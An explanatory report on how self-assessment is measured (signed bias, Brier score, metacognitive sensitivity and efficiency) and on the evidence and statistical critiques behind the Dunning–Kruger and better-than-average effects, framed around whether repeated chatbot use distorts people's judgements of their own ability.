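# Can conversational AI make people worse at judging their own abilities over repeated use?

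## What calibrated self-assessment is and how it is scored

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of how well they perform a task. It is calibrated when their stated confidence matches their actual success, so about 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence are right. Psychologists have measured this for over a century, mostly with quizzes, memory tests and perception tasks that people do on their own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT complicate self-assessment because they do part of the work that people would otherwise use to judge their own skill. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people become worse at judging their own ability when they use a chatbot day after day.

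A charity worker might use a chatbot to write funding applications that read well and win money, then apply for a job whose interview includes an hour of writing without a chatbot. If the worker has to predict how that hour will go, the successful applications are weak evidence, because they show what the worker and the chatbot produce together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) makes the general point that novices' essays used to reveal their inexperience, but a novice with AI can hand in something that looks like an expert's work because the system supplies part of the competence. The paper is a conceptual synthesis without new data, but this point follows from how people use the tools.

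### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and performance, and controlling what one does in response. A writer who notices that a paragraph isn't working is monitoring, and rewriting it or asking for help is control. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant. The paper treats choosing how much work to hand over as a form of control that depends on monitoring, because learners base the choice on how well they think they already understand the material.

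A chatbot user has three things to monitor: their unaided ability, their joint performance with the assistant, and the assistant's reliability. Suppose our charity worker would score 5 out of 10 on a writing test alone and 8 with the chatbot, and the chatbot would also score 8 by itself. If the worker believes all three scores are 8, they overestimate their unaided ability by 3 points but are right about the other two. A sceptical colleague with the same scores might know they would get 5 alone but think the chatbot would get only 4, and so judge their own ability accurately while underestimating the tool.

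The other two scores don't determine the joint score, because it also depends on which suggestions the person accepts. Someone who gets 5 alone might reach 9 by catching the chatbot's mistakes, or only 6 by overruling it when it is right.

The errors also have different consequences. Overestimating the assistant leads people to accept bad suggestions, while overestimating their own unaided ability can lead them to reject good ones. The second error matters most when the assistant is no longer available. Maier and colleagues note that learners have to judge separately whether the help gets the task done and whether they are learning to do it without help.

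It matters what an experiment asks people to judge. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with AI, and examined whether they could tell how well they had done. The participants were judging their joint performance with AI, and a person who misjudges that may still know exactly how they would do alone.

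### Ten answers, scored

Suppose the charity worker (from here on, "the writer") corrects ten faulty sentences without the chatbot and, after each one, states the chance that the correction is right. A colleague corrects the same ten sentences, and both get the same six right and the other four wrong.

| Sentence | Correction | Writer's confidence | Colleague's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 80% |
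| 2 | right | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 80% |
| 5 | right | 40% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | wrong | 80% | 40% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 40% |

**Signed bias** is average confidence minus average accuracy. Positive values mean overconfidence and negative values mean underconfidence. Some studies subtract confidence from accuracy instead, so the sign needs checking before comparing results. Both people here average 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so each has a signed bias of zero.

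A signed bias near zero can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This can happen between people, when some overestimate themselves and others underestimate themselves. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans to predict the results of American football games and then to estimate how many of their predictions would come true. On average, people got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, a signed bias of about −2 percentage points. But their **absolute error**, the size of each person's miss regardless of direction, averaged 15.7 points.

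Absolute error computed from totals still misses errors that cancel out within one person's ratings. The writer's ten ratings add up to an expected six right answers, and six were right, so the absolute error is also zero.

A **calibration curve** shows the problem by grouping answers by stated confidence and plotting the share of right answers in each group. For a perfectly calibrated person, the points lie on the diagonal. The writer was right on 60% of the answers rated at 40% and on 60% of those rated at 80%, so the curve is flat. The colleague was right on 20% of the answers rated at 40% and on all of those rated at 80%. That curve is steeper than the diagonal, which means the colleague should have been less confident in the first group and more confident in the second.

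The **Brier score**, which began as a check on weather forecasts, condenses this into one number. Write *f* for the confidence in an answer, as a proportion, and *c* for the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (*f* − *c*)²

and lower is better. The writer's three right answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each, the three right answers at 40% contribute 0.36 each, the two wrong answers at 80% contribute 0.64 each, and the two wrong answers at 40% contribute 0.16 each. The total is 2.80 and the average 0.28. The colleague's comes to 0.12. Someone who had said "60%" ten times over would have scored 0.24, so the writer's varied ratings are worse than ratings that never vary at all.

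Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a standard guide to these measures, set out how the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*

*O* is the variance of the outcomes, which equals the overall share of correct answers multiplied by the overall share of wrong ones. *C*, calibration, is the average squared gap between the confidence in each group of answers and the share correct in that group. *R*, resolution, is the average squared gap between the share correct in each group and the share correct overall. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

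For both the writer and the colleague, *O* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and *C* is 0.04 because each group of ratings is 20 points away from its true success rate. They differ only in resolution, which is zero for the writer, whose two groups have the same success rate, and 0.16 for the colleague. The writer's score is therefore 0.24 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.28, and the colleague's is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0.16 = 0.12.

The writer lacks **metacognitive sensitivity**, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual score for it is the area under a type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Each point on the curve represents a confidence cut-off, such as 50%, and plots the share of right answers above that cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. Joining the points for every possible cut-off gives the curve.

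The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the writer, the right answer has the higher rating in 6 pairs, the lower rating in 6, and the same rating in 12. The area is therefore (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.50, the score expected from random ratings. For the colleague, the right answer has the higher rating in 20 pairs and the same rating in 4, so the area is (20 + 4/2)/24, or about 0.92.

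The writer is therefore unbiased overall but cannot tell which corrections are wrong. This is a serious practical problem because people who want to recheck their weakest work, or pass it to someone else, need to know which work that is.

Conversely, someone can distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly and still be overconfident. Fleming and Lau imagine a quiz-taker who gets 60% right and rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. Her area under the curve is a perfect 1.0 because she rates every right answer above every wrong one. But her signed bias is +26 points, and her Brier score of 0.26 is worse than if she had said "60%" throughout. The area under the curve does not measure the overall level of confidence. It is also undefined for someone whose answers are all right or all wrong, which is a problem for studies in which the assistant is nearly always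 correct.

Many older studies report a correlation between confidence and correctness, often gamma, instead of the area. Fleming and Lau advise against this because such correlations also change with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

### What happens to the measures when performance changes

An assistant usually changes how many answers are right, and most of these scores move when that happens, even if self-knowledge stays the same.

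A person's Brier score can improve just because they get more answers right, even if they still cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's accuracy from 60% to 90%, and in both cases the person gives their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer. Their Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09.

A more basic reason sensitivity depends on performance is that people who know the material better have more to base their confidence on. Someone who guesses on every question gets some right by luck but can't tell which ones. To correct for this dependence on performance, researchers use methods from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two kinds of things apart.

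Take the task of sorting sentences into faulty and sound. Performance on it is

*d′* = *z*(share of faulty sentences called faulty) − *z*(share of sound sentences called faulty)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person who calls 69% of the faulty sentences faulty, and 31% of the sound ones, has a *d′* of about 1. **Meta-*d′*** is worked out from the confidence ratings. It is the *d′* at which an ideal judge, whose confidence used all the evidence behind the answers, would show the same sensitivity as this person. Because the two numbers share a unit, their ratio, meta-*d′*/*d′*, expresses sensitivity relative to performance. Fleming and Lau call this metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is the theoretical ideal, and on their reading a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost when people rate their confidence.

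Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested how well the correction works. Across three large datasets, both the area under the curve and raw meta-*d′* rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. The ratio fell by only about 0.2 of a standard deviation, a slight overcorrection. Rahnev concludes that the ratio remains a good default.

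The ratio becomes unstable when *d′* is small, so Rahnev advises keeping *d′* above 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct. He also warns against taking a ratio below 1 as proof that evidence was lost, since mixing easy and hard items can also shift it. The ratio is also poorly repeatable. In the one data set that followed people over several days, the agreement between one day's ratio and another's was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with 400 answers behind each figure, compared with 0.84 for *d′* itself. That is a real problem for a study of change over months, which also needs many test items.

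Another reason for caution with AI is that all of Rahnev's data come from two-choice perceptual tasks, such as deciding which of two letters appears more often on a screen, and the test of the correction varied only how hard the stimuli were. He says the logic applies less readily when the task itself changes. Giving someone a chatbot changes the task, because the answer may now come from the machine and the person may never have considered the evidence behind it. Meta-*d′* in its usual form also requires a choice between two options, so it cannot score an essay. For most work with assistants, the workable choice is to report signed bias and the area under the curve together, alongside the change in performance.

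### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that are all commonly called "overconfidence". Overestimation is believing that one scored higher than one did, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher among others than one does, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate, whether the belief is too high or too low. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the students are overprecise, even though those twenty did better than they thought.

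Overplacement needs a correction for people who really are better. Moore and Healy score it as

(own expected score − other's expected score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

so that someone who expects to beat another person by two points, and does, has overplaced by nothing.

They then measured all three errors in the same people. Eighty-two students each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some very hard. After each quiz, the students assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Honest answers earned the most money. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, students overestimated their own score by 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they underestimated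 their own score by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high. On the medium quizzes, both errors were close to zero.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. When students were about 90% sure that a range contained the true score, it did so only 73% of the time.

So signed bias also changes with difficulty, but in the opposite direction from overplacement. If an assistant makes a hard task easy, these results suggest that people would overestimate the joint score less and overplace themselves more, even with no change in how they judge themselves. A study that measured only one of the two could therefore report that AI makes people more modest, if it measured overestimation, or more vain, if it measured overplacement.

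Moore and Healy object to the most common question format, which asks for confidence answer by answer. On a two-option question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, a person who is too sure of being right is both overestimating their performance and being overprecise, and researchers cannot separate the two errors. Moore and Healy prefer to ask people about their score on a whole set of questions.

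Fleming and Lau, conversely, criticize the single global rating, which cannot separate bias from sensitivity because it doesn't record which answers the person doubted. If asked for a total, the writer and the colleague would presumably both say "six" and both be right, so their ratings would not show the difference between them. Cash and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement by asking for a probability after every football prediction and an estimate of the total at the end, which adds one question for participants. Much of the older literature has only the global rating, including the original experiments behind the long dispute over whether low scorers know how badly they have done.

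## The Dunning–Kruger pattern: how much is statistical artifact

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the Cornell University psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on jokes, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they thought they had done. They reported that the bottom quarter, on average, did better than 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than 62%. Popular retellings turned this into a rule that stupid people are too stupid to know it. Since 2002, critics have argued that much or all of the finding is a statistical artifact, meaning it comes from how researchers measure and sort people and would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability.

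In the Dunning–Kruger pattern, low scorers overestimate themselves most, and high scorers overestimate themselves less or underestimate themselves. Both sides of the debate accept that the pattern appears in the data, but they disagree about what causes it.

### Four tests at Cornell

In the first test, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored the students on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The second test had 20 logic questions from a law school admission guide, and the third had 20 questions on English grammar. The fourth had ten card problems. In each, participants saw four cards and a rule, such as "a vowel on one side means an odd number on the other", and had to say which cards they would need to turn over to check the rule.

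For each test, Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average result with its average self-estimate.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter, percentile: actual / estimated | Bottom quarter, score: actual / estimated | Top quarter, percentile: actual / estimated | Top quarter, score: actual / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 / 58 | – | – | – |
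| Logic | 45 | 12 / 62 | 9.6 / 14.2 of 20 | 86 / 68 | 16.9 / 14.0 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 / 61 | 9.2 / 12.9 of 20 | 89 / 70 | 16.4 / 16.9 of 20 |
| Cards | 140 | 13 / 53 | 0.3 / 5.5 of 10 | 90 / 79 | 10 / about 9 of 10 |

The percentile columns show overplacement and the score columns show overestimation, and a group can show one without the other. On the logic test, the students' average estimate of their score was nearly correct (13.3, compared with an actual 12.9), but on average they placed themselves at the 61st percentile. The bottom and top quarters gave nearly the same score estimate, about 14, although their actual scores were more than 7 points apart.

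Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by a "dual burden". In grammar, for example, the knowledge needed to write a correct sentence is also needed to recognize one, so people who lack it make mistakes and can't see them. On their account, high scorers know how they did but wrongly assume that others did about as well.

They tested the explanation in two ways. Some weeks after the grammar test, they asked the bottom and top quarters of scorers to grade five other students' answers. The bottom quarter's grades correlated 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the top quarter. Seeing the other students' answers also led the top quarter to raise their estimates of their own rank, which made those estimates more accurate, but the bottom quarter did not lower theirs.

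After the card problems, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes on a training packet that taught them how to solve such problems. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. The low scorers in the trained half thought they had solved 5.3 problems before training and 1.0 afterwards, which was close to the truth. The untrained low scorers' estimates rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

### How the pattern can arise without any special deficit

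Suppose a class takes a test with an average score of *m*. Each student's score *x* is their skill (the score they would average over many such tests) plus noise, such as lucky guesses or a badly worded question. The test's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. With a reliability of 0.7, students who score 5 points below average are typically only 3.5 points below average in skill, because the lowest scorers include more than their share of unlucky people:

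expected skill = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

This is regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme score on a noisy measure tend to be less extreme on another.

Now suppose that everyone estimates their own score by the same method. Their estimates rise by *b* points for every extra point of skill, and everyone adds the same dose of optimism, *k*:

estimate = *m* + *k* + *b*(skill − *m*)

If *b* is below 1, people's estimates differ less than their skills do, as one would expect from people who can't see their score and fall back on a general impression. Putting the first line into the second and subtracting the real score gives the expected gap between estimate and score:

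gap = *k* + (1 − *br*)(*m* − *x*)

Suppose a class takes a 20-item test with an average score of 10, a reliability (*r*) of 0.7, a *b* of 0.6 and an optimism of 2 points, so *br* is 0.42 and 1 − *br* is 0.58. Even though everyone in the class is equally good at self-assessment, someone who scores 5 overestimates their score by 2 + 0.58 × 5 = 4.9 points, and someone who scores 15 underestimates theirs by 0.9.

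Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that some regression was inevitable, but argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as their top quarter. The optimism term can produce this difference. Without it, the student who scores 5 and the student who scores 15 each miss by 2.9 points. Adding 2 points to everybody's estimate increases the low scorer's miss to 4.9 points and reduces the high scorer's to 0.9. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002, combining regression with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average.

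Ackerman and colleagues made the statistical point in the same year with random numbers. Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* recounts that they generated 500 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.19, called one number in each pair "knowledge" and the other "self-report", and sorted the pairs into quarters by knowledge. The top quarter averaged 1.36 on knowledge and 0.27 on self-report. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 and −0.21, which looks like gross overestimation on a plot, even though the simulation included no people who could lack insight.

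Kruger and Dunning's own grammar results fit the formula well. From the bottom quarter to the top, scores rose by 7.2 points and estimates by 4.0, or 0.56 per point of score. A straight line through those two groups predicts an average estimate of 15.2 for the whole class, whose average score was 13.3, and the actual average estimate matched. The logic and card tests fit less well. The class's average estimate was 0.8 points below the line on the logic test and 0.5 below it on the card test. The bottom quarter may therefore have been further off than a single formula for everyone would predict, though on the logic test that group was only eleven people.

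### The ends of the scale

A student who scores 3 out of 100 can hardly underestimate their grade, and one who scores 100 can't overestimate it. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) tried to explain the whole pattern by such limits. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their grade out of 100, and gave a bonus point to anyone who came within 3 points. Their model assumes that a prediction is the true grade plus random error, kept between 0 and 100. Near the bottom, the limit cuts off low guesses, so the average guess is too high. Near the top, it cuts off high guesses, so the average is too low.

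Magnus and Peresetsky's model does produce the familiar shape, but their data don't support their conclusion that the effect needs no psychological explanation. Their standard estimate of the random error has a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, which matches the scatter of the predictions. With errors of that size, the limits of the scale barely affect a student in the middle of the range, and the average grade was about 40. The curve also fits less well among high scorers, although few students scored that high. To get a close fit throughout, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the standard deviation to 29.6, more than twice the observed scatter. Limits clearly exaggerate the pattern on very easy or very hard tests, and in the card problems. Elsewhere, the loose link between estimate and skill probably explains more of the pattern than the limits do.

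### Removing the noise in the test

Regression in the gap formula comes from both the test's unreliability and the weak correlation between skill and self-estimate. Researchers have often treated these two sources as one, but the second would remain even with a perfect test.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, corrected students' exam results for unreliability. Dunning later reported that this made only a negligible difference to how much the bottom performers overestimated themselves, and he has repeatedly cited the result as an answer to the regression objection. Replication Index replies that the result does not address the main objection. In the worked example, a perfectly reliable test would reduce the low scorer's overestimate from 4.9 to 4.0 points, and the remaining 4 points still involve no special deficit.

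Another way to deal with test noise is to sort people by one test and measure their error on a second. Bad luck on the sorting test then has no bearing on the error, and the formula becomes

gap = *k* + *r*(1 − *b*)(*m* − *x*)

where *x* is now the score on the sorting test.

| Expected gap in the worked example | Sorting score 5 | Sorting score 10 | Sorting score 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test for sorting and for error | +4.9 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
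| One perfectly reliable test | +4.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Separate tests for sorting and for error | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 |

So using separate tests should shrink the pattern without removing it. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a study that found this. Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared the students' estimates of their exam results with the actual results. The pattern weakened somewhat but remained. Dunning takes this as support for his view, but a single rule for everyone, with *b* below 1, predicts the same result.

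McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured insight directly. They registered their analysis plan in advance and gave 151 students and graduates visual puzzles with two possible answers each. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. In the next 90, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their overall score and rank. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, with skill on the first set correlating −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score.

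The confidence ratings support only part of the dual-burden account. Poor performers did have lower metacognitive sensitivity, meaning they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But their metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-*d′*/*d′*, was no lower than anyone else's. They had less evidence to go on, but used it about as well as strong performers did. They were also less confident than strong performers.

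It is harder to tell whether they were unconfident enough. The poorest performers scored barely above chance and gave an average confidence rating of about 2.3, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriate because the best performers gave about the same rating when they got a puzzle wrong. But the scale ran from "very uncertain" to "very certain" without percentages, so we can't check whether 2.3 was too high for people who were close to guessing.

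McIntosh and colleagues then estimated how much of the pattern was explained by people's performance and how much by the measures of insight. Performance explained all of it, and differences in insight had a weak effect in the opposite direction. They consider the dual-burden account refuted. This analysis deserves less weight than the confidence ratings, because estimation error is the estimate minus the performance score, so performance was likely to dominate.

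Two of their other findings hint that the cause is general. First, they had earlier found the same pattern when people pointed at a dot or recalled where it had been, although Kruger and Dunning had limited their explanation to skills in which knowing the rules makes a person competent. Kruger and Dunning gave basketball coaches as an example of where the explanation fails, because coaches understand the game but may play it badly. Second, people in the puzzle experiment underestimated their scores on average, which makes *k* negative, and the high scorers' estimates were further off than the low scorers', as the formula predicts.

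### Looking for a bend in the line

If low scorers really have less insight, their self-estimates should differ from other people's in ways that shared optimism and regression to the mean don't produce. Their estimates should scatter more widely, because they are closer to guesses. They should also follow ability less closely, so a line relating self-estimates to ability should be flatter at the low end than at the high end.

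Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed a test for each. The Glejser test fits a straight line and checks whether people's distances from it shrink as ability rises. Quadratic regression looks for the bend by fitting

self-estimate = *a* + *b*₁ × ability + *b*₂ × ability²

and checking whether *b*₂ is positive. They applied both to 929 members of the public who had rated their own intelligence and taken a standard reasoning test. The correlation between ability and the size of people's misses was only −0.05, and the line was essentially straight.

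In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), Hiller objected to how the two researchers had converted people's self-ratings into IQ points. People had rated themselves against others by marking one of 25 boxes, and Gignac and Zajenkowski assigned the boxes IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps of 5. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks someone who ticks box 20 of 25 more likely means "about the 80th percentile", or an IQ of about 112. If so, equal steps exaggerate overestimation among able people and hide it among the less able. Gignac and Zajenkowski reran the analysis with Hiller's conversion and again reported no Dunning–Kruger effect in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023).

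Other small studies mostly had similar results. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, tested 281 people, mostly students. Sorting them into quarters showed the pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but the newer tests gave some support only for verbal intelligence. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, asked 425 people, and then another 317, to invent uses for objects such as bricks and tyres. The pattern again appeared when people were sorted into quarters, but not consistently in the newer tests. Lebuda and colleagues also point out that the Glejser test can't tell overestimation from underestimation, which makes the bend the more informative sign.

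The larger samples do show a bend. Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) found a modest one in a representative survey of Americans. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used data on 4,429 people born in Britain in a single week of 1970. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into a measure of ability, and answers to seven questions, such as whether the child was clever or good at mathematics, into a measure of self-assessment. Their *b*₂ was 0.119, with both measures in standard deviations. By their equation, self-assessment rises with ability at a rate of about 0.32 for people one standard deviation below average in ability and 0.79 for people one above.

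Adding the bend raised the share of variation explained from 25.0% to 27.6%. Adamecz and colleagues call this a 10% improvement and compare it with 1.1% in the American survey. If that 1.1% is a share of all variation, as such figures usually are, the fair comparison is with the increase of 2.6 percentage points.

Hiller's worry about scales also applies here. The children answered yes or no, or chose among three options, so the least able could not answer any lower, which would by itself flatten the line at the bottom. Dropping the most and least able 10% did not remove the bend. But when Adamecz and colleagues used percentiles instead of scores, the improvement fell from 10% to about 2%. The bend is probably real, but it is small, and its size depends heavily on how one spaces the answers. These data also cannot show that any of the children overestimated their scores, because none of them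 were asked to estimate a score.

### Evidence for a real difference in insight

A better test would model how people judge each of their answers and check whether low performers do it differently. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths did this in *A rational model of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2021). They repeated two of the Cornell studies, on logic and grammar, with more than 3,500 people in each. In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. They extended this model to cover people's judgements of their own performance. According to Dunning, the version that best fitted the data assumed that poor performers were more likely to misjudge whether their answers were right.

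This is the best evidence that the dual burden contributes something. It conflicts with McIntosh and colleagues less than it might seem, since they also found that poor performers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The disagreement is over whether that inflates self-estimates. It could, because people who can't judge their performance from their answers have to rely on what they already believed about themselves, and if that belief is flattering, their estimate will be too high. In the formula, *b* would then be lower for less skilled people. The large British sample shows a bend in that direction.

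*Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) offers weaker support. The study asked 653 students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their score on a quiz and then say how sure they were of the estimate. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average but estimated 71. These students were less sure of their estimates than the top quarter, which suggests some awareness. But within the bottom quarter, students whose estimates were further off were more sure of them, while the reverse was true in the top quarter. Coutinho and colleagues read this as a lack of awareness among low performers.

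A simpler explanation is possible because, in every quarter, students who gave themselves higher scores were more confident in their estimates. A big miss is nearly always a high estimate in the bottom quarter and more often a low one in the top quarter. Big misses would therefore go with more confidence in the bottom quarter and less in the top, even if both groups had the same insight.

Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is harder to dismiss as a statistical artifact. Regression can't make people lower their estimate of a test they have already taken, and the trained students did so because they could now see their mistakes. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the original gap came from not seeing those mistakes, because teaching people to solve the problems is close to giving them the answer key, and nearly anyone with the key would revise a bad estimate of their score.

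### A claim that the pattern runs backwards

According to a 2026 University of Bath announcement, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026, *Psychological Review*) reanalysed large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in both test scores and people's predictions. The university reported that overconfidence was common at all levels of ability but greatest among the most able, so the Dunning–Kruger effect may be the wrong way round.

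A plot can show the Dunning–Kruger pattern even when more skilled people overestimate themselves more. Suppose reliability is only 0.5, optimism is 2 points and *b* is 1.2, so that self-estimates rise faster than skill. People whose true skill is 5 points below average then overestimate themselves by 1 point, and those whose skill is 5 points above average overestimate by 3. But if researchers sort these people by a single noisy test, those who score 5 points below average seem to overestimate by 4 points, and those who score 5 points above seem to be exactly right.

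Dawson and de Meza also have a theory of why able people might be overconfident. They argue that excessive self-belief leads to damaging decisions, but that able people suffer less from it and gain more from seeming able. Overconfidence can therefore work as a reliable signal of ability, and evolution may have favoured it.

However, the reversal requires *b* to be above 1, and other evidence suggests it is below 1. In the Cornell grammar test, estimates rose by 0.56 points per point of score, so *b* could exceed 1 only if the test's reliability were under 0.56, which is poor for a 20-item test. Sorting people by a separate test gives stronger evidence, because whether overestimation rises or falls with skill then depends only on whether *b* is above or below 1, however noisy the tests are. Feld and colleagues and McIntosh and colleagues both sorted people that way and found that the less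 skilled still overestimated more. The limits of the scale could account for some of this, since people near the top have little room to overestimate. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the reversal, so for now it is better to treat it as a challenge to the old reading than as a replacement for it.

### What survives

As Dunning argues, the errors are real whatever their cause. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average. A hospital that relied on those students to say when they needed help would have a problem even if regression to the mean caused the errors.

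People who know less about a subject also seem to be worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The grading task at Cornell, the puzzle experiment and Jansen and colleagues' model all support this. Someone who struggles to grade a classmate's grammar test will presumably also struggle to check a chatbot's grammar.

Even the critics expect low skill to go with high confidence, but only when people follow a wrong rule. Dunning and colleagues asked people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year, get £200, and are quite sure of it. People with no rule to follow are more aware that they don't know. McIntosh and colleagues allow for such cases but consider them untypical. The card problems may be one such case, because an average score of 0.3 out of 10 looks more like a consistent mistake than guessing. That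 would help explain why the training worked so well.

The steepness of the plot, however, is a poor measure of self-knowledge. If the test in the worked example were shorter and its reliability fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the person who scores 5 would appear to overestimate by 5.5 points instead of 4.9, even if everyone judged themselves exactly as before. The same caution applies to the flatter pattern that some researchers have found among people working with AI, and to any change in the pattern between two tests of the same people.

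## The better-than-average effect: bias or reasonable inference

Krueger and Mueller explained the Dunning–Kruger pattern partly by people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Psychologists have usually treated this effect as a bias, because only half of a group can be above its median. But two economists have shown that most members of a group can reasonably believe they are in its better half. Some experiments on flattering chatbots use "better than average" ratings as an outcome, and a rise in those ratings is therefore not necessarily a sign of harm.

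### How large the effect is

Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, combined 291 samples from 124 published articles, with more than 965,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations better than the average person. If the ratings follow a normal curve, about 78% of people put themselves above average.

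The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. The last column below shows how much of the effect remains if journals strongly favoured results in the expected direction, the harshest assumption Zell and colleagues tried.

| Question format | Example | Effect | Effect under the harshest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Are you above or below average? | 1.00 | 0.68 |
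| Direct | How do you compare with the average person, from "much less" to "much more"? | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | Rate yourself, then rate the average person | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Percentile | What percentage of people are worse than you? | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The effect was larger for personality traits such as kindness (0.89) than for abilities such as mathematics (0.51). Under the most severe assumption about publication bias, the figure for abilities falls to 0.09. Zell and colleagues doubt that the bias was that strong, and estimating it from the data lowered the overall effect only from 0.78 to 0.72. Still, the evidence is weakest for abilities, which matter most to the question in this report.

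None of these figures measures how accurate people's self-ratings were. Zell and colleagues compared self-ratings with the midpoint of a scale or with people's ratings of the average person, and left out studies that compared people's judgements of their performance on a specific test with their scores. Some of the people who rated themselves above average were presumably right. Most of a group can even be better than its mean. If one driver in ten has had five crashes and the other nine have had none, those nine have all had fewer crashes than the mean.

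### Why most people can expect to be above the median

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* that better-than-average ratings can't show overconfidence by themselves, because perfectly rational people could produce them. They argued that this is true even when people rate themselves by percentile, although only half of a group can be above its median.

Suppose 300 drivers are split into three equal groups, with yearly accident risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The drivers know these risks but not which group they belong to, and their only evidence is whether they had an accident this year.

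| Yearly risk | Drivers | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The safer half of the drivers consists of the whole 0.1 group and half of the 0.3 group. Of the 200 drivers without an accident, 90 + 35 = 125 are in the safer half, so each of the 200 should estimate a 62.5% chance of being above the median. Two thirds of all drivers can therefore say "I am probably better than the median driver" without making a mistake. For the 100 who had an accident, the chance is (10 + 15)/100, or 25%. The average chance across all 300 drivers is 50%.

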